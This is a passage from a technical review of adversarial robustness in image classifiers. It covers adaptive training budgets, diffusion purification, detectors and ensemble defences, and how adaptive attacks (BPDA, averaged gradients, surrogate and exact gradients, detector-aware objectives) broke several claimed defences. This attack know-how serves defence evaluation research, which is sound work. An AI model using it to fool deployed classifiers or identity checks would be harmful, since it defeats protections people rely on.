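Compared with PGD training at 8/255, MMA with the largest cap is about three points less accurate at 4/255 but more than six points more accurate at 16/255. PGD training at 16/255 is even more accurate against large attacks, but its clean accuracy is 15 points lower. Although the TRADES network was trained at a fixed budget of about 8/255, it outperforms MMA up to 12/255 and trails by less than two points beyond that.

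The cap is an implicit budget. Raising it from 12/255 to 32/255 lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy at 16/255 by 7, the same kind of trade-off that a larger ε brings. However, a poor choice of cap does much less harm than a poor choice of ε, since doubling ε from 8/255 to 16/255 in PGD training lowers clean accuracy by 16 points. Only 0.8% of test images withstand an attack of 32/255, so raising the cap further would probably change little.

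MMA's results were less favourable under AutoAttack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) re-tested 49 networks, including the MMA network with the largest cap. AutoAttack includes two versions of PGD: one maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other uses a different loss to target nine wrong labels in turn. The table gives accuracy at 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES, almost the same).

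| Network | First reported | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on the other loss | All of AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.0% |
| MMA | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
| TRADES | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% | 53.1% |

The two versions of PGD give similar results on the PGD-trained network but differ by eight points on MMA, so the usual attack misses many of MMA's adversarial examples. Under AutoAttack, MMA is less robust than a PGD-trained network that also has higher clean accuracy (87.1% against 84.4%). Ding and colleagues' 320 attacks estimated TRADES's robust accuracy almost exactly but overstated MMA's by nearly six points. At 16/255, an error of that size would eliminate most of MMA's lead over PGD training.

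MMA's other results held up better. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, its robust accuracy was 91.4%, against 88.5% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 budget of 0.5, its robust accuracy was 66.1%, almost identical to the figure first reported, although the four other networks tested at that budget all had higher clean and robust accuracy.

### Budgets adjusted image by image

Balaji and colleagues adjust each image's budget by trial instead of measuring the distance to the boundary. In each pass they run PGD at slightly more than the image's current budget, and raise the budget by a fixed step if the network still gives the right label. If the label is wrong, they try the current budget, and lower it by a step if the label is wrong there too. They average the result with the old budget so that the budget changes slowly.

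An untrained network mislabels nearly everything, which would make all the budgets collapse at once, so training starts with a warm-up at one fixed ε, usually for ten epochs on CIFAR-10. The warm-up affects the trained network's accuracy, so its ε is another implicit budget. A ResNet-18 reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 41.2% at 8/255 with the warm-up, compared with 89.6% and 38.1% without it.

On CIFAR-10, Balaji and colleagues tested with PGD attacks of up to 1,000 steps. Their ResNet-18 was 4 percentage points more accurate than a model trained at a fixed 8/255 on clean images and 1 point less accurate on attacks at 8/255. A larger network did better on both. On ImageNet, they compared a ResNet-50 with one trained at a fixed 16/255.

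| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16/255 | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| Adjusted per image | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |

The curves cross between 8/255 and 12/255, so the adjusted network suits a defender who expects small attacks. All the robust accuracy figures are too high, because each attack had to reach one randomly chosen wrong label, whereas a real attacker could choose whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. In Croce and Hein's test, another ImageNet network fell from 63.4% to 27.6% at only 4/255.

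Azizmalayeri and Rohban (2021) later reported a less favourable comparison in *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training*. They attacked both kinds of ResNet-18 with 40 rounds of PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The per-image method had 82.5% clean and 47.9% robust accuracy, while a network trained at a fixed 10/255 had 80.0% and 53.4%. The per-image method thus gained 2.5 clean points but lost 5.5 robust ones. This is a worse trade-off than lowering the training budget from 8/255 to 4/255 in Hou and Liu's matrix, which gained 4.4 clean points and lost 6.5 robust ones.

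Customized adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts every image at a budget of zero and raises that image's budget by a small step whenever the attack fails, up to a maximum that the designer sets. It also makes the target label less certain as the budget grows. Cheng, Lei and colleagues reason that a network should not be fully confident about an image that an attack has pushed to the boundary between two classes.

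Cheng and colleagues claimed 73% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 93.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 58.6% under PGD for the best earlier network. Without a result under AutoAttack, the 73% should carry little weight. In Croce and Hein's study, no CIFAR-10 network with clean accuracy above 91% kept more than 35% at 8/255, and three with reported robust accuracy between 57% and 67% fell to between 27% and 34%. Cheng and colleagues themselves noticed that networks trained on softened labels tend to resist PGD better than the Carlini-Wagner attack, which suggests that PGD's loss was a poor guide for finding adversarial examples.

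### Charging the attacker for distance

The Lagrangian method of Azizmalayeri and Rohban removes the limit on the training attack and puts a cost on its size instead:

$$\max_\delta\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big) - \lambda\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The attacker keeps moving away from the original image as long as each extra unit of distance raises the loss by more than λ. Suppose that moving one image by a distance r adds 3r − r² to the loss. With λ = 1 the attacker stops at r = 1, and with λ = 2 at r = 0.5. If moving a second image adds only 1.5r − r², the attacker stops at r = 0.25 with λ = 1 and does not move at all with λ = 2. So one value of λ produces a different attack size for each image. In practice, the attacker makes large changes to images that the network labels correctly and confidently, and almost none to images that it confidently mislabels.

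Azizmalayeri and Rohban approximate the maximum in five steps, increasing the penalty on distance and reducing the step size as they go. They argue that the method should help against unfamiliar attacks because moving slightly farther from the point where the attacker stops raises the loss at a rate of only λ. This argument holds only for small differences in attack size, so it gives no reason to expect robustness to an attack twice as large as those in training.

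The experiments do not test that either. The table shows accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 under 40 rounds of PGD.

| Training | No attack | L2, 0.75 | L2, 1 | L2, 1.25 | L-inf, 6/255 | L-inf, 8/255 | L-inf, 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 budget 1.3 | 78.6 | 59.8 | 51.5 | 45.1 | 54.4 | 45.6 | 37.5 |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 10/255 | 80.0 | 51.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 | 60.8 | 53.4 | 45.8 |
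| Lagrangian | 80.4 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 46.5 | 57.8 | 48.1 | 38.8 |

The Lagrangian network beats the L2 specialist in every column and loses to the L-infinity specialist by 3 to 7 points on L-infinity attacks. But no attack here exceeds the budget of the specialist trained for its norm, so these results are not evidence about over-budget attacks. The method's clearest gain is against seven kinds of change that no network had trained on, including warping, recolouring and blur. It averaged 55.4% on these, compared with 47.7% for the L2 specialist and 40.8% for the L-infinity specialist.

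Part of that gain may come from using a smaller budget for difficult images. When Azizmalayeri and Rohban kept ordinary L-infinity PGD training but cut the budget for images whose correct class had a probability below one half, the average over the seven changes rose from 40.8% to 44.5%.

The parameter λ is an implicit budget, since a lower λ allows larger changes and reduces clean accuracy. Azizmalayeri and Rohban chose attack sizes that gave all the methods similar clean accuracy. The L-infinity figures in the table come from ordinary PGD, which uses gradient signs and was not the strongest version available. They found that using scaled gradients instead cut the L2 specialist's accuracy at 16/255 from 18.0% to 10.6%. These results still need to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

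### Training the gradients instead of the images

If a network's loss rises only when the image changes in ways people would notice, small attacks should have little effect. Researchers had observed that in adversarially trained networks, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input looks roughly like the object in the picture, whereas in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Two groups tried to produce object-like gradients directly and test whether this made networks robust.

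Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, trained a classifier alongside a second network, a discriminator, that learns to distinguish training images from the classifier's gradients. A small adaptor layer first rescales the gradients so that they look more like images. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to produce gradients that the discriminator classifies as images. The method, JARN, took 217 seconds per epoch, compared with 704 for PGD training.

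Chan and colleagues write that JARN by itself has no ε in training, but their algorithm adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to every training image, which is an implicit budget. Noise alone gave some apparent robustness on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy at 8/255 as the attack gets stronger.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 5 rounds | PGD, 10 rounds | PGD, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
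| Uniform noise | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| PGD training | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

JARN's accuracy nearly halves between 10 and 20 rounds of attack, a sign that the attack had not converged. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced it to 0.26%. Chan and colleagues had ruled out gradient masking because adversarial examples made on other networks lowered accuracy less than direct attacks did. This check was reasonable, but it could not show that the direct attack was strong enough.

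Chan and colleagues used the combined version in their comparison with fixed-budget training, which covered several attack sizes and 5 to 20 rounds of PGD. They report that it beat networks trained at 8/255 and 12/255, but their description appears to cover attacks only up to 8/255. The combined version also trains on attacked images, so it is no longer budget-agnostic. Its accuracy drops by 5 points between 10 and 20 rounds, compared with 1.4 points for PGD training, so its lead of less than a point would probably disappear under a longer attack.

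Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, had more success. They chose a target direction for each image and each class, and penalised the angle between that direction and the gradient of the class's score. The simplest targets point from the image towards another image of the class. The best come from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change a noisy image to make it look more like a typical image, or more like a typical dog. Subtracting the first estimate from the second leaves the part of the change that makes the image more dog-like.

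They tested with AutoAttack from the start, at the standard budgets and at twice those budgets. The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | No attack | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1 | L-inf, 8/255 | L-inf, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned gradients | 78.6% | 55.4% | 30.4% | 24.0% | 1.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 0.5 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 18.8% | 19.6% | 0.5% |
| PGD, L-infinity budget 8/255 | 82.5% | 56.6% | 25.3% | 37.6% | 8.0% |

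The aligned network has real robustness although it was not trained on attacked images. It trails the L2 specialist by 5 points at a budget of 0.5 and leads it by almost 12 at a budget of 1. In the L-infinity norm, it trails the matching specialist at both budgets.

Ganz and colleagues concede that an L2 specialist trained at 1 would do better against attacks of that size, but say that it would lose a lot of clean accuracy. Their own network has already lost as much clean accuracy as Azizmalayeri and Rohban's L2 specialist, which is also a ResNet-18 and was trained at 1.3. Both have a clean accuracy of 78.6%, but at an L2 budget of 1 the specialist keeps 51.5% and the aligned-gradient network 30.4%. The specialist was tested with PGD and the aligned-gradient network with AutoAttack, but AutoAttack took less than 4 points off any of the L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested.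 A defender worried about L2 attacks of size 1 would do better to train at a fixed budget larger than 1.

Aligned gradients compare better with adversarial training where adversarial training works badly. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, they gave 74.8% clean accuracy and 43.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, against 54.9% and 28.3% for L-infinity PGD training. Adding the alignment penalty to TRADES at 8/255 also raised accuracy at that budget from 43.5% to 45.8% and clean accuracy by 1.6 points.

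The designer still chooses the weight of the penalty and the noise level at which to query the diffusion model. Ganz and colleagues found that a heavier penalty gave more robustness. Neither setting is a distance, so it is harder to predict which attack sizes a given choice will cover.

### Per-image budgets since 2020

Researchers soon came to see variable budgets as a way to move along the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) groups larger and adaptive training budgets together for this reason. In its experiments, raising the training budget 10% and 20% above 8/255 improved robust accuracy only marginally. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) notes that MMA did not beat standard adversarial training under AutoAttack. Its own method avoids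 searching for each image's boundary and instead uses preset formulas that give larger budgets to images the network already handles well.

The older methods MMA and CAT remain the usual examples of adapting the budget to each image, as in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025). Newer papers make more modest claims about what a variable budget can do. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a base budget of 8/255. It ranks the images in each batch by the network's confidence, assigns budgets by rank and also adjusts the labels, much as CAT did. Teymourian and colleagues keep ε fixed for all images and adapt only the step size. In both methods the designer still picks a budget before training starts.

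## Purification and detection tested by attackers who know the defence

Unlike the training methods described so far, which all change the classifier, purification and detection act on the input. Much of their apparent strength came from tests in which the attacker ignored the purifier or detector, or could not compute useful gradients through it.

### Diffusion purification and its noise level

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which later studies use as the standard example. It works in three steps:

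1. Choose a time t* between 0 (no noise) and 1 (almost pure noise), and mix the received image x with Gaussian noise z.
2. Run a diffusion model backwards from t* to 0, removing a little noise at each step.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The mixture in the first step is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\;x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;z$$

where α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. Under the linear noise schedule that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, describe, a t* of 0.1 scales the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, for pixel values between −1 and 1. The noise is then about five times as large as the most an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change any value.

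Nie and colleagues prove that as t* grows, the noisy attacked images become statistically harder to distinguish from noisy clean ones, which favours adding more noise. They also prove a bound on the distance between the purified image and the original, but this bound grows with t*, which favours adding less. Neither theorem gives the best t*, so the researchers found it by experiment. Clean accuracy fell steadily as t* rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

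The table gives the levels they used. The last column applies Lee and Kim's schedule to every row.

| Images | Attack | t* | Noise as a share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 0.075 | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.1 | 10% |
| ImageNet | L-infinity, 4/255 | 0.15 | 21% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | L-infinity, 16/255 | 0.4 or 0.5 | 80% or 92% |

(One passage in the paper swaps the two CIFAR-10 levels.) The face classifier had to recognise only one attribute, such as eyeglasses, which may be why it tolerated so much noise. The right t* therefore depends on the images and task as well as the attack, but it is still an implicit budget. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under one attack at 8/255 from 77.4% to 81.4%.

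In its first tests on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same size without extra data. With t* at 0.125 and a different classifier, it kept 70.0% at 8/255, 70.9% at an L2 budget of 1, and 55.0% against an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their colours. A network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8% on the same tests.

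### How gradients mislead an attacker

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. The defence may include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. It may use random processing, which makes the gradient different each time. It may also run a long chain of network evaluations, which can make the gradient shrink to nothing or blow up.

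In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that claimed white-box security without a certificate, all from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. The paper introduced two ways around masking that attackers still use. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the defence normally but computes the gradient using a simpler function in its place, often one that returns its input unchanged. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over several runs of a randomised defence.

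Two of the audit's warning signs are that robust accuracy does not fall as the budget grows and that it survives an attack of unlimited size. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) warns that the five usual signs do not catch every case, so passing these checks is weak evidence that a defence is robust.

### Stronger attacks on purifiers

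DiffPure is random and runs a network many times in succession, so it presents an attacker with two of these problems at once. Storing every step for the gradient calculation also takes more memory than most graphics processors have. Researchers have tried four ways round this:

- BPDA skips the purifier in the gradient calculation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this suits blurring and JPEG compression, which leave an image nearly unchanged, but not diffusion, which alters even clean images considerably.
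- The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used, reconstructs the gradient by solving a second equation. Numerical errors can make the result inaccurate.
- Lee and Kim compute gradients through a surrogate purifier that removes the same noise in fewer steps.
- Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save only the image after each step and recompute the rest when needed. This gives exact gradients with constant memory, at about twice the running time.

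The table compares earlier and later robust accuracy figures. Each later attack averages over 20 random runs. GDMP is another diffusion purifier. The energy-based purifier takes 1,500 small random steps towards images that its model rates as typical.

| Purifier and test | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 70.6% (AutoAttack, adjoint) | 46.8% (PGD, surrogate; Lee and Kim) |
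| Same | 70.6% (AutoAttack, adjoint) | 42.8% (adaptive-step PGD, exact; Du and colleagues) |
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 78.6% (AutoAttack, adjoint) | 77.7% (PGD, exact; Du and colleagues) |
| DiffPure, ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 40.9% (AutoAttack, adjoint) | 22% (PGD, exact; Du and colleagues) |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.6% (BPDA) | 24.1% (PGD, surrogate; Lee and Kim) |
| Energy-based, CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 54.9% (BPDA) | 6.1% (PGD, exact; Du and colleagues) |

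Better gradients account for most of the fall. When Lee and Kim ran PGD with adjoint gradients, DiffPure kept 74.4% accuracy. Switching only to surrogate gradients lowered this to 46.8%. The choice of attack also mattered, as AutoAttack left 63.6% in their tests. BPDA was ineffective here. Du and colleagues measured 86.1% with it and 41.8% with exact gradients. DiffPure thus falls more than 20 points behind the adversarially trained network it had seemed to beat. The ImageNet figure comes from 100 images, so its margin of error is about ±8 points.

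The L2 result, however, hardly changed. DiffPure's noise seems to give real protection against short attacks and far less against long ones, and the theory of randomized smoothing suggests a reason. A purifier that votes over many noisy runs is itself a smoothed classifier. At a t* of 0.1, its noise has a standard deviation σ of about 0.17 on the 0-to-1 scale. An L2 attack of 0.5 is about 3σ long, inside the 3.8σ limit on what Cohen and colleagues' sampling procedure can certify. An L-infinity attack that moves every value by 8/255 has an L2 length of 1.74, or about 10σ.

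Random defences also make it hard to say when an attack has succeeded. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported an accuracy of 46.9% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues purified that attack's images 50 times each and took the majority label, accuracy rose to 61.6%. They attribute the difference to counting an attack as successful as soon as any random run misclassifies the image. An image that the system labels correctly 98% of the time has an 87% chance of being misclassified at least once in 100 runs. Counting this way is misleading if the defender takes a majority vote, but appropriate if the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

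Some evidence suggests that purifiers remove little of the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested attackers who know the random draws in advance, and attributes most of the robustness to randomness that hides the effective attack directions. Nie and colleagues' results support this, since accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when they used a deterministic denoiser at the same t*. The gap probably comes partly from real smoothing and partly from confusing the attacker, since better attacks later closed most of it.

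An attacker can also limit changes by visual similarity instead of a norm budget. DiffBreak does this with smooth, large-scale changes, and noise hides these less well than it hides fine detail. In *TARO* (2026), this attack reduced the accuracy of a DiffPure variant to 0.0% on CIFAR-10, although the test used only 64 images. The paper's own purifier resisted the attack better. Other recent work has also adopted stricter tests. *NADD* (2026) uses PGD with averaged gradients, as Lee and Kim recommend, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) gives the attacker the random seed, though the attack still approximates the gradients with BPDA.

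### Choosing the noise for each input

If the noise level t* is an implicit budget, a purifier could try to set it separately for each input. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) does this with a method called SSNI. It uses a diffusion model to estimate the direction in which an image would become more typical. The length of that estimate, called the score norm, indicates how unusual the image is, and SSNI converts it into a noise level for that image. The formula still requires a reference level t*, which the designer must choose.

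*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests SSNI on a different kind of image, web-shop pages read by AI agents, with an attacker who does not know the defence. On 60 attacked pages, SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy and a purifier called DC-4 kept 87.5%, although their clean accuracy was almost equal. The paper concludes that robustness on these pages came from the global noise level, and that estimating the level from each input added nothing.

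A detector can also decide which inputs need purifying. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) applies this to recordings. Purification can then be stronger, because inputs the detector accepts are not damaged by it. The paper's adaptive test uses BPDA with averaged gradients. BPDA did badly against DiffPure, so a good result under this attack would be weak evidence of robustness. The detector also gives the attacker another component to fool.

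### Detecting attacked inputs

A statistical detector measures some property of the input and rejects values that are rare among clean inputs. For example, it might subtract a blurred copy from each image and average the squares of what remains. Suppose that, with pixel values in units of 1/255, this average has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 across clean images, and the detector rejects any image above 140. An attack that moves every pixel value up or down by ε, in a fine pattern unrelated to the image, adds about ε² to the average.

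| Attack size (in units of 1/255) | Average measurement | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.3% |
| 2 | 104 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 116 | 11.5% |
| 8 | 164 | 88.5% |
| 16 | 356 | nearly 100% |

Large changes are easier to detect because the trace grows with the square of their size, while the natural variation between images stays the same. Lowering the threshold would catch smaller attacks but reject more clean images.

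These rates apply only to an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who knows it can include it in the objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big) - c\,\max\big(0,\;D(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

Here D is the detector's measurement, τ is its threshold and c is the weight the attacker gives to avoiding rejection. In the example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could use half the values to smooth away the image's natural fine detail, which lowers the average by about 32. Using the other half to mislead the classifier raises it by about 32, so the measurement stays at 100. The detector makes the attack harder because only half the values can be used to mislead the classifier, but its measurement no longer reflects the attack's size.

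An attacker need not use the whole budget. An attacker allowed a change of 16/255 can make one of 4/255 if the detector catches anything larger. A detector that works only on large changes therefore leaves the classifier to handle the small ones.

Other detectors classify the input alongside transformed copies, for example blurred, compressed or with fewer colours, and reject it if the outputs differ too much. Clean images usually keep their label under such changes, whereas an attack that has only just crossed a decision boundary often fails after a slight blur. Larger attacks are not always easier to catch this way, because a big enough change can push the input and all its copies well inside the same wrong class.

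An attacker who knows the transformations can aim for that agreement by adding up the loss over all the copies. Attacks on the transformations show that this is feasible. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, JPEG compression kept 40.0% accuracy against an attacker who did not know about it and 8.3% against one who did. With added Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. Robust detection is not an easy alternative in theory either, because a detector that resisted every attack within a budget could be turned into a classifier robust at half that budget, though perhaps an impractically slow one.

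### Ensemble everything everywhere

A defence can also combine transformed copies of an image to choose its label, instead of using them to detect an attack. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, stack four versions of each image, at resolutions from 32 by 32 down to 4 by 4, with random noise, shifts and colour changes. They also take separate predictions from many of the network's internal layers, because they noticed that an attack that fools the final layer often fails to fool earlier ones.

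A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. For each class, it then takes a middling score, such as the third highest across layers, instead of the average, so an attacker who completely fools one layer gains little.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. They also took it as a sign of robustness that attacks on the network produced changes people could recognise as the target class. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network from the published code and attacked 100 test images with progressively better methods.

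| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Same, computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Same, with gradients averaged over random runs | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Same, with more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The biggest single improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from computing it on a version without CrossMax and then using it on the real system. CrossMax had made the gradients less useful without making the network much more robust. A simple test could have revealed the weakness earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the last layer so that every input was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original evaluation found only 60% of those examples. The case also shows that recognisable gradients do not guarantee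 robustness, although the aligned-gradient network of Ganz and colleagues was somewhat robust.

The attackers first reported reducing accuracy almost to zero, but they had also made a serious mistake. Their code measured each round's change from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that after 20 rounds the changes could reach 160/255. The figures in the table come from the corrected attack, which saves its images so that a separate program can check them.

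Fort also reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under attacks that stay within the budget, which is better than 13.8% but less than half the original claim. He adds that some successful attacks changed what people saw. Given a short list of classes, a lecture audience agreed with the network that an altered house was a road and an altered sea was a mountain. This is a fair objection to counting every changed label as an error, but two images are too few to tell how often it applies.

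### The two budget curves of DRIFT

*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) is a more recent attempt to defend with randomness. It places four small filters in front of a fixed classifier and picks one at random for each input. It trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions, which should prevent one perturbation from working against all of them. DRIFT also trains against PGD at 4/255, so it has an explicit training budget.

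The budget curves cover an attacker who does not know about the filters and one who averages gradients over 5, 10 or 20 random runs. The table gives accuracy in percent for ViT-B/16, an image transformer, on ImageNet.

| Attacker | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the filters | – | 76.1 | 74.7 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 58.6 |
| 5 runs | 82.0 | 74.6 | 57.6 | 37.5 | – | – |
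| 10 runs | 77.2 | 64.5 | 44.4 | 24.8 | – | – |
| 20 runs | 76.1 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 18.5 | – | – |

The top row, in which DRIFT loses only 16 points between 4/255 and 20/255, overstates its robustness to over-budget attacks. Guesmi and Shafique call those figures an upper bound, and at 8/255 an attacker who knows the filters and uses 20 runs lowers accuracy by 50 points. The non-adaptive test also does little to distinguish a good defence from a poor one. On another network, removing the terms that separate the gradients barely changed non-adaptive accuracy, from 76.2% to 75.7%, but cut adaptive accuracy from 53.8% to 3.7%.

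Even the adaptive curve probably overstates accuracy under attack, because accuracy was still falling between 10 and 20 runs, by about 6 points at both 4/255 and 8/255. Guesmi and Shafique's headline comparison with other defences uses only 5 runs. Five random draws include all four filters 23% of the time, so most gradient steps in that comparison left out at least one filter. An attacker who knows the number of filters could compute all four gradients at every step with less work than five draws, but Guesmi and Shafique do not report this test. Their checks for masked gradients found a smooth loss and accurate slopes but did not measure how much further averaging would lower accuracy.

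### The cost of a strong attack

Defenders can argue that few attackers would go to this much effort. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes one limited attack on a diffusion purifier that took about 2,000 hours of graphics-processor time. A later, successful attack on 64 images took two high-end processors two days, or about an hour and a half of processor time per image. Du and colleagues' attacks can also take several days. Keeping the defence secret makes attacks harder still, since the adaptive attacks above require knowledge of the defence and most also need its weights.

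How much protection this gives depends on how much each success is worth to the attacker. An hour and a half per image may deter someone who needs thousands of altered images, but not someone who needs only one to pass an identity check. The time needed also falls as methods improve. Even without exact gradients, Lee and Kim's surrogate came within about 5 points of the exact attack that followed three years later.

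The defender also spends computation on every input, attacked or not. Guesmi and Shafique measured 17 seconds per ImageNet image for DiffPure at its recommended noise level, compared with 0.4 milliseconds for DRIFT. At DiffPure's speed, the majority vote over 50 purified copies used in Du and colleagues' evaluation would take about 14 minutes per image if the copies were purified one after another. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes its own diffusion purifier, uses exact attacks in testing and calls the computation they require "high yet worthwhile", because a test that uses less can give a false sense of security.

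## Hybrid models trained for a range of budgets

Adversarial training usually exposes a network to attacks of one size. A designer can instead train it on attacks of many sizes. This gives a hybrid defence, because the designer chooses a range of budgets but doesn't have to guess which one the attacker will use.

### Raising the budget until the attack succeeds

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) presented an early version, intended to avoid a "robustness cliff", a sharp drop in accuracy when the attacker's budget is slightly larger than the training budget. For example, the MNIST specialist's accuracy fell from 91% at a budget of 0.3 to 15% at 0.4.

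Their training attack starts at a small budget and multiplies it by a fixed factor every few rounds until the network mislabels the image or the rounds run out. On CIFAR-10, PGD starts at a budget of 0.01 and raises it by half every five rounds. If the network first mislabels an image in round 12, the image enters the training batch with a change of at most 0.0225. If the network still labels it correctly after all 50 rounds, the change can be up to 0.38. Images that are easily mislabelled therefore get small changes, as they do in MMA training, and the network does not train on changes too large for it to resist.

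These budgets are Wasserstein distances, which measure a change to an image as the amount of brightness moved times how far it moves. Moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel is a Wasserstein distance of 0.1. An attack of that size reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. The network trained with the rising budget was 76% accurate under the same attack and 80.7% accurate on clean images.

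Wong and colleagues did not train a network at a fixed Wasserstein budget for comparison, so it is unclear whether the rising budget removed the sharp drop in accuracy or only moved it to a larger budget. The top of the training range is an implicit budget. On MNIST it was 2.1, and the test attacks stopped just below it, at about 2.

### Blind adversarial training

Stopping at the first successful attack produces training images just across the decision boundary. Xie, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Blind Adversarial Training*, argue that this is a poor place for them. The boundary moves a great deal during training, so some of these changes are far too large, and altered images from two classes can end up overlapping. Their method trims the changes in each update:

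1. Use DeepFool, a minimum-norm attack, to find a change that takes each image just past the boundary.
2. Calculate the average length of these changes.
3. Shorten every change that is longer than the average to the average length.
4. Multiply all the changes by 0.9, which pulls the altered images back from the boundary.
5. Train on the original and altered images with equal weight.

If DeepFool finds changes of length 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3. The cutoff reduces the 6 to 3, and the scaling then reduces the three lengths to 0.9, 1.8 and 2.7. Xie and colleagues prove that, for two points and a one-layer network, training with the trimmed changes can find the most robust boundary, which is midway between the points, but training with the untrimmed changes cannot.

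The factor of 0.9 has much the same effect as choosing ε, which this method does not require. Setting the factor to 0 gives ordinary training. On MNIST, Xie and colleagues found that larger factors increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy. The table compares blind training with PGD specialists under L-infinity PGD, in percent. The attack sizes differ between datasets.

| Dataset and attack sizes | Training | No attack | Small | Medium | Large |
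|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | Blind | 98.5 | 95.6 | 72.6 | 5.8 |
| | PGD at 0.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 93.8 |
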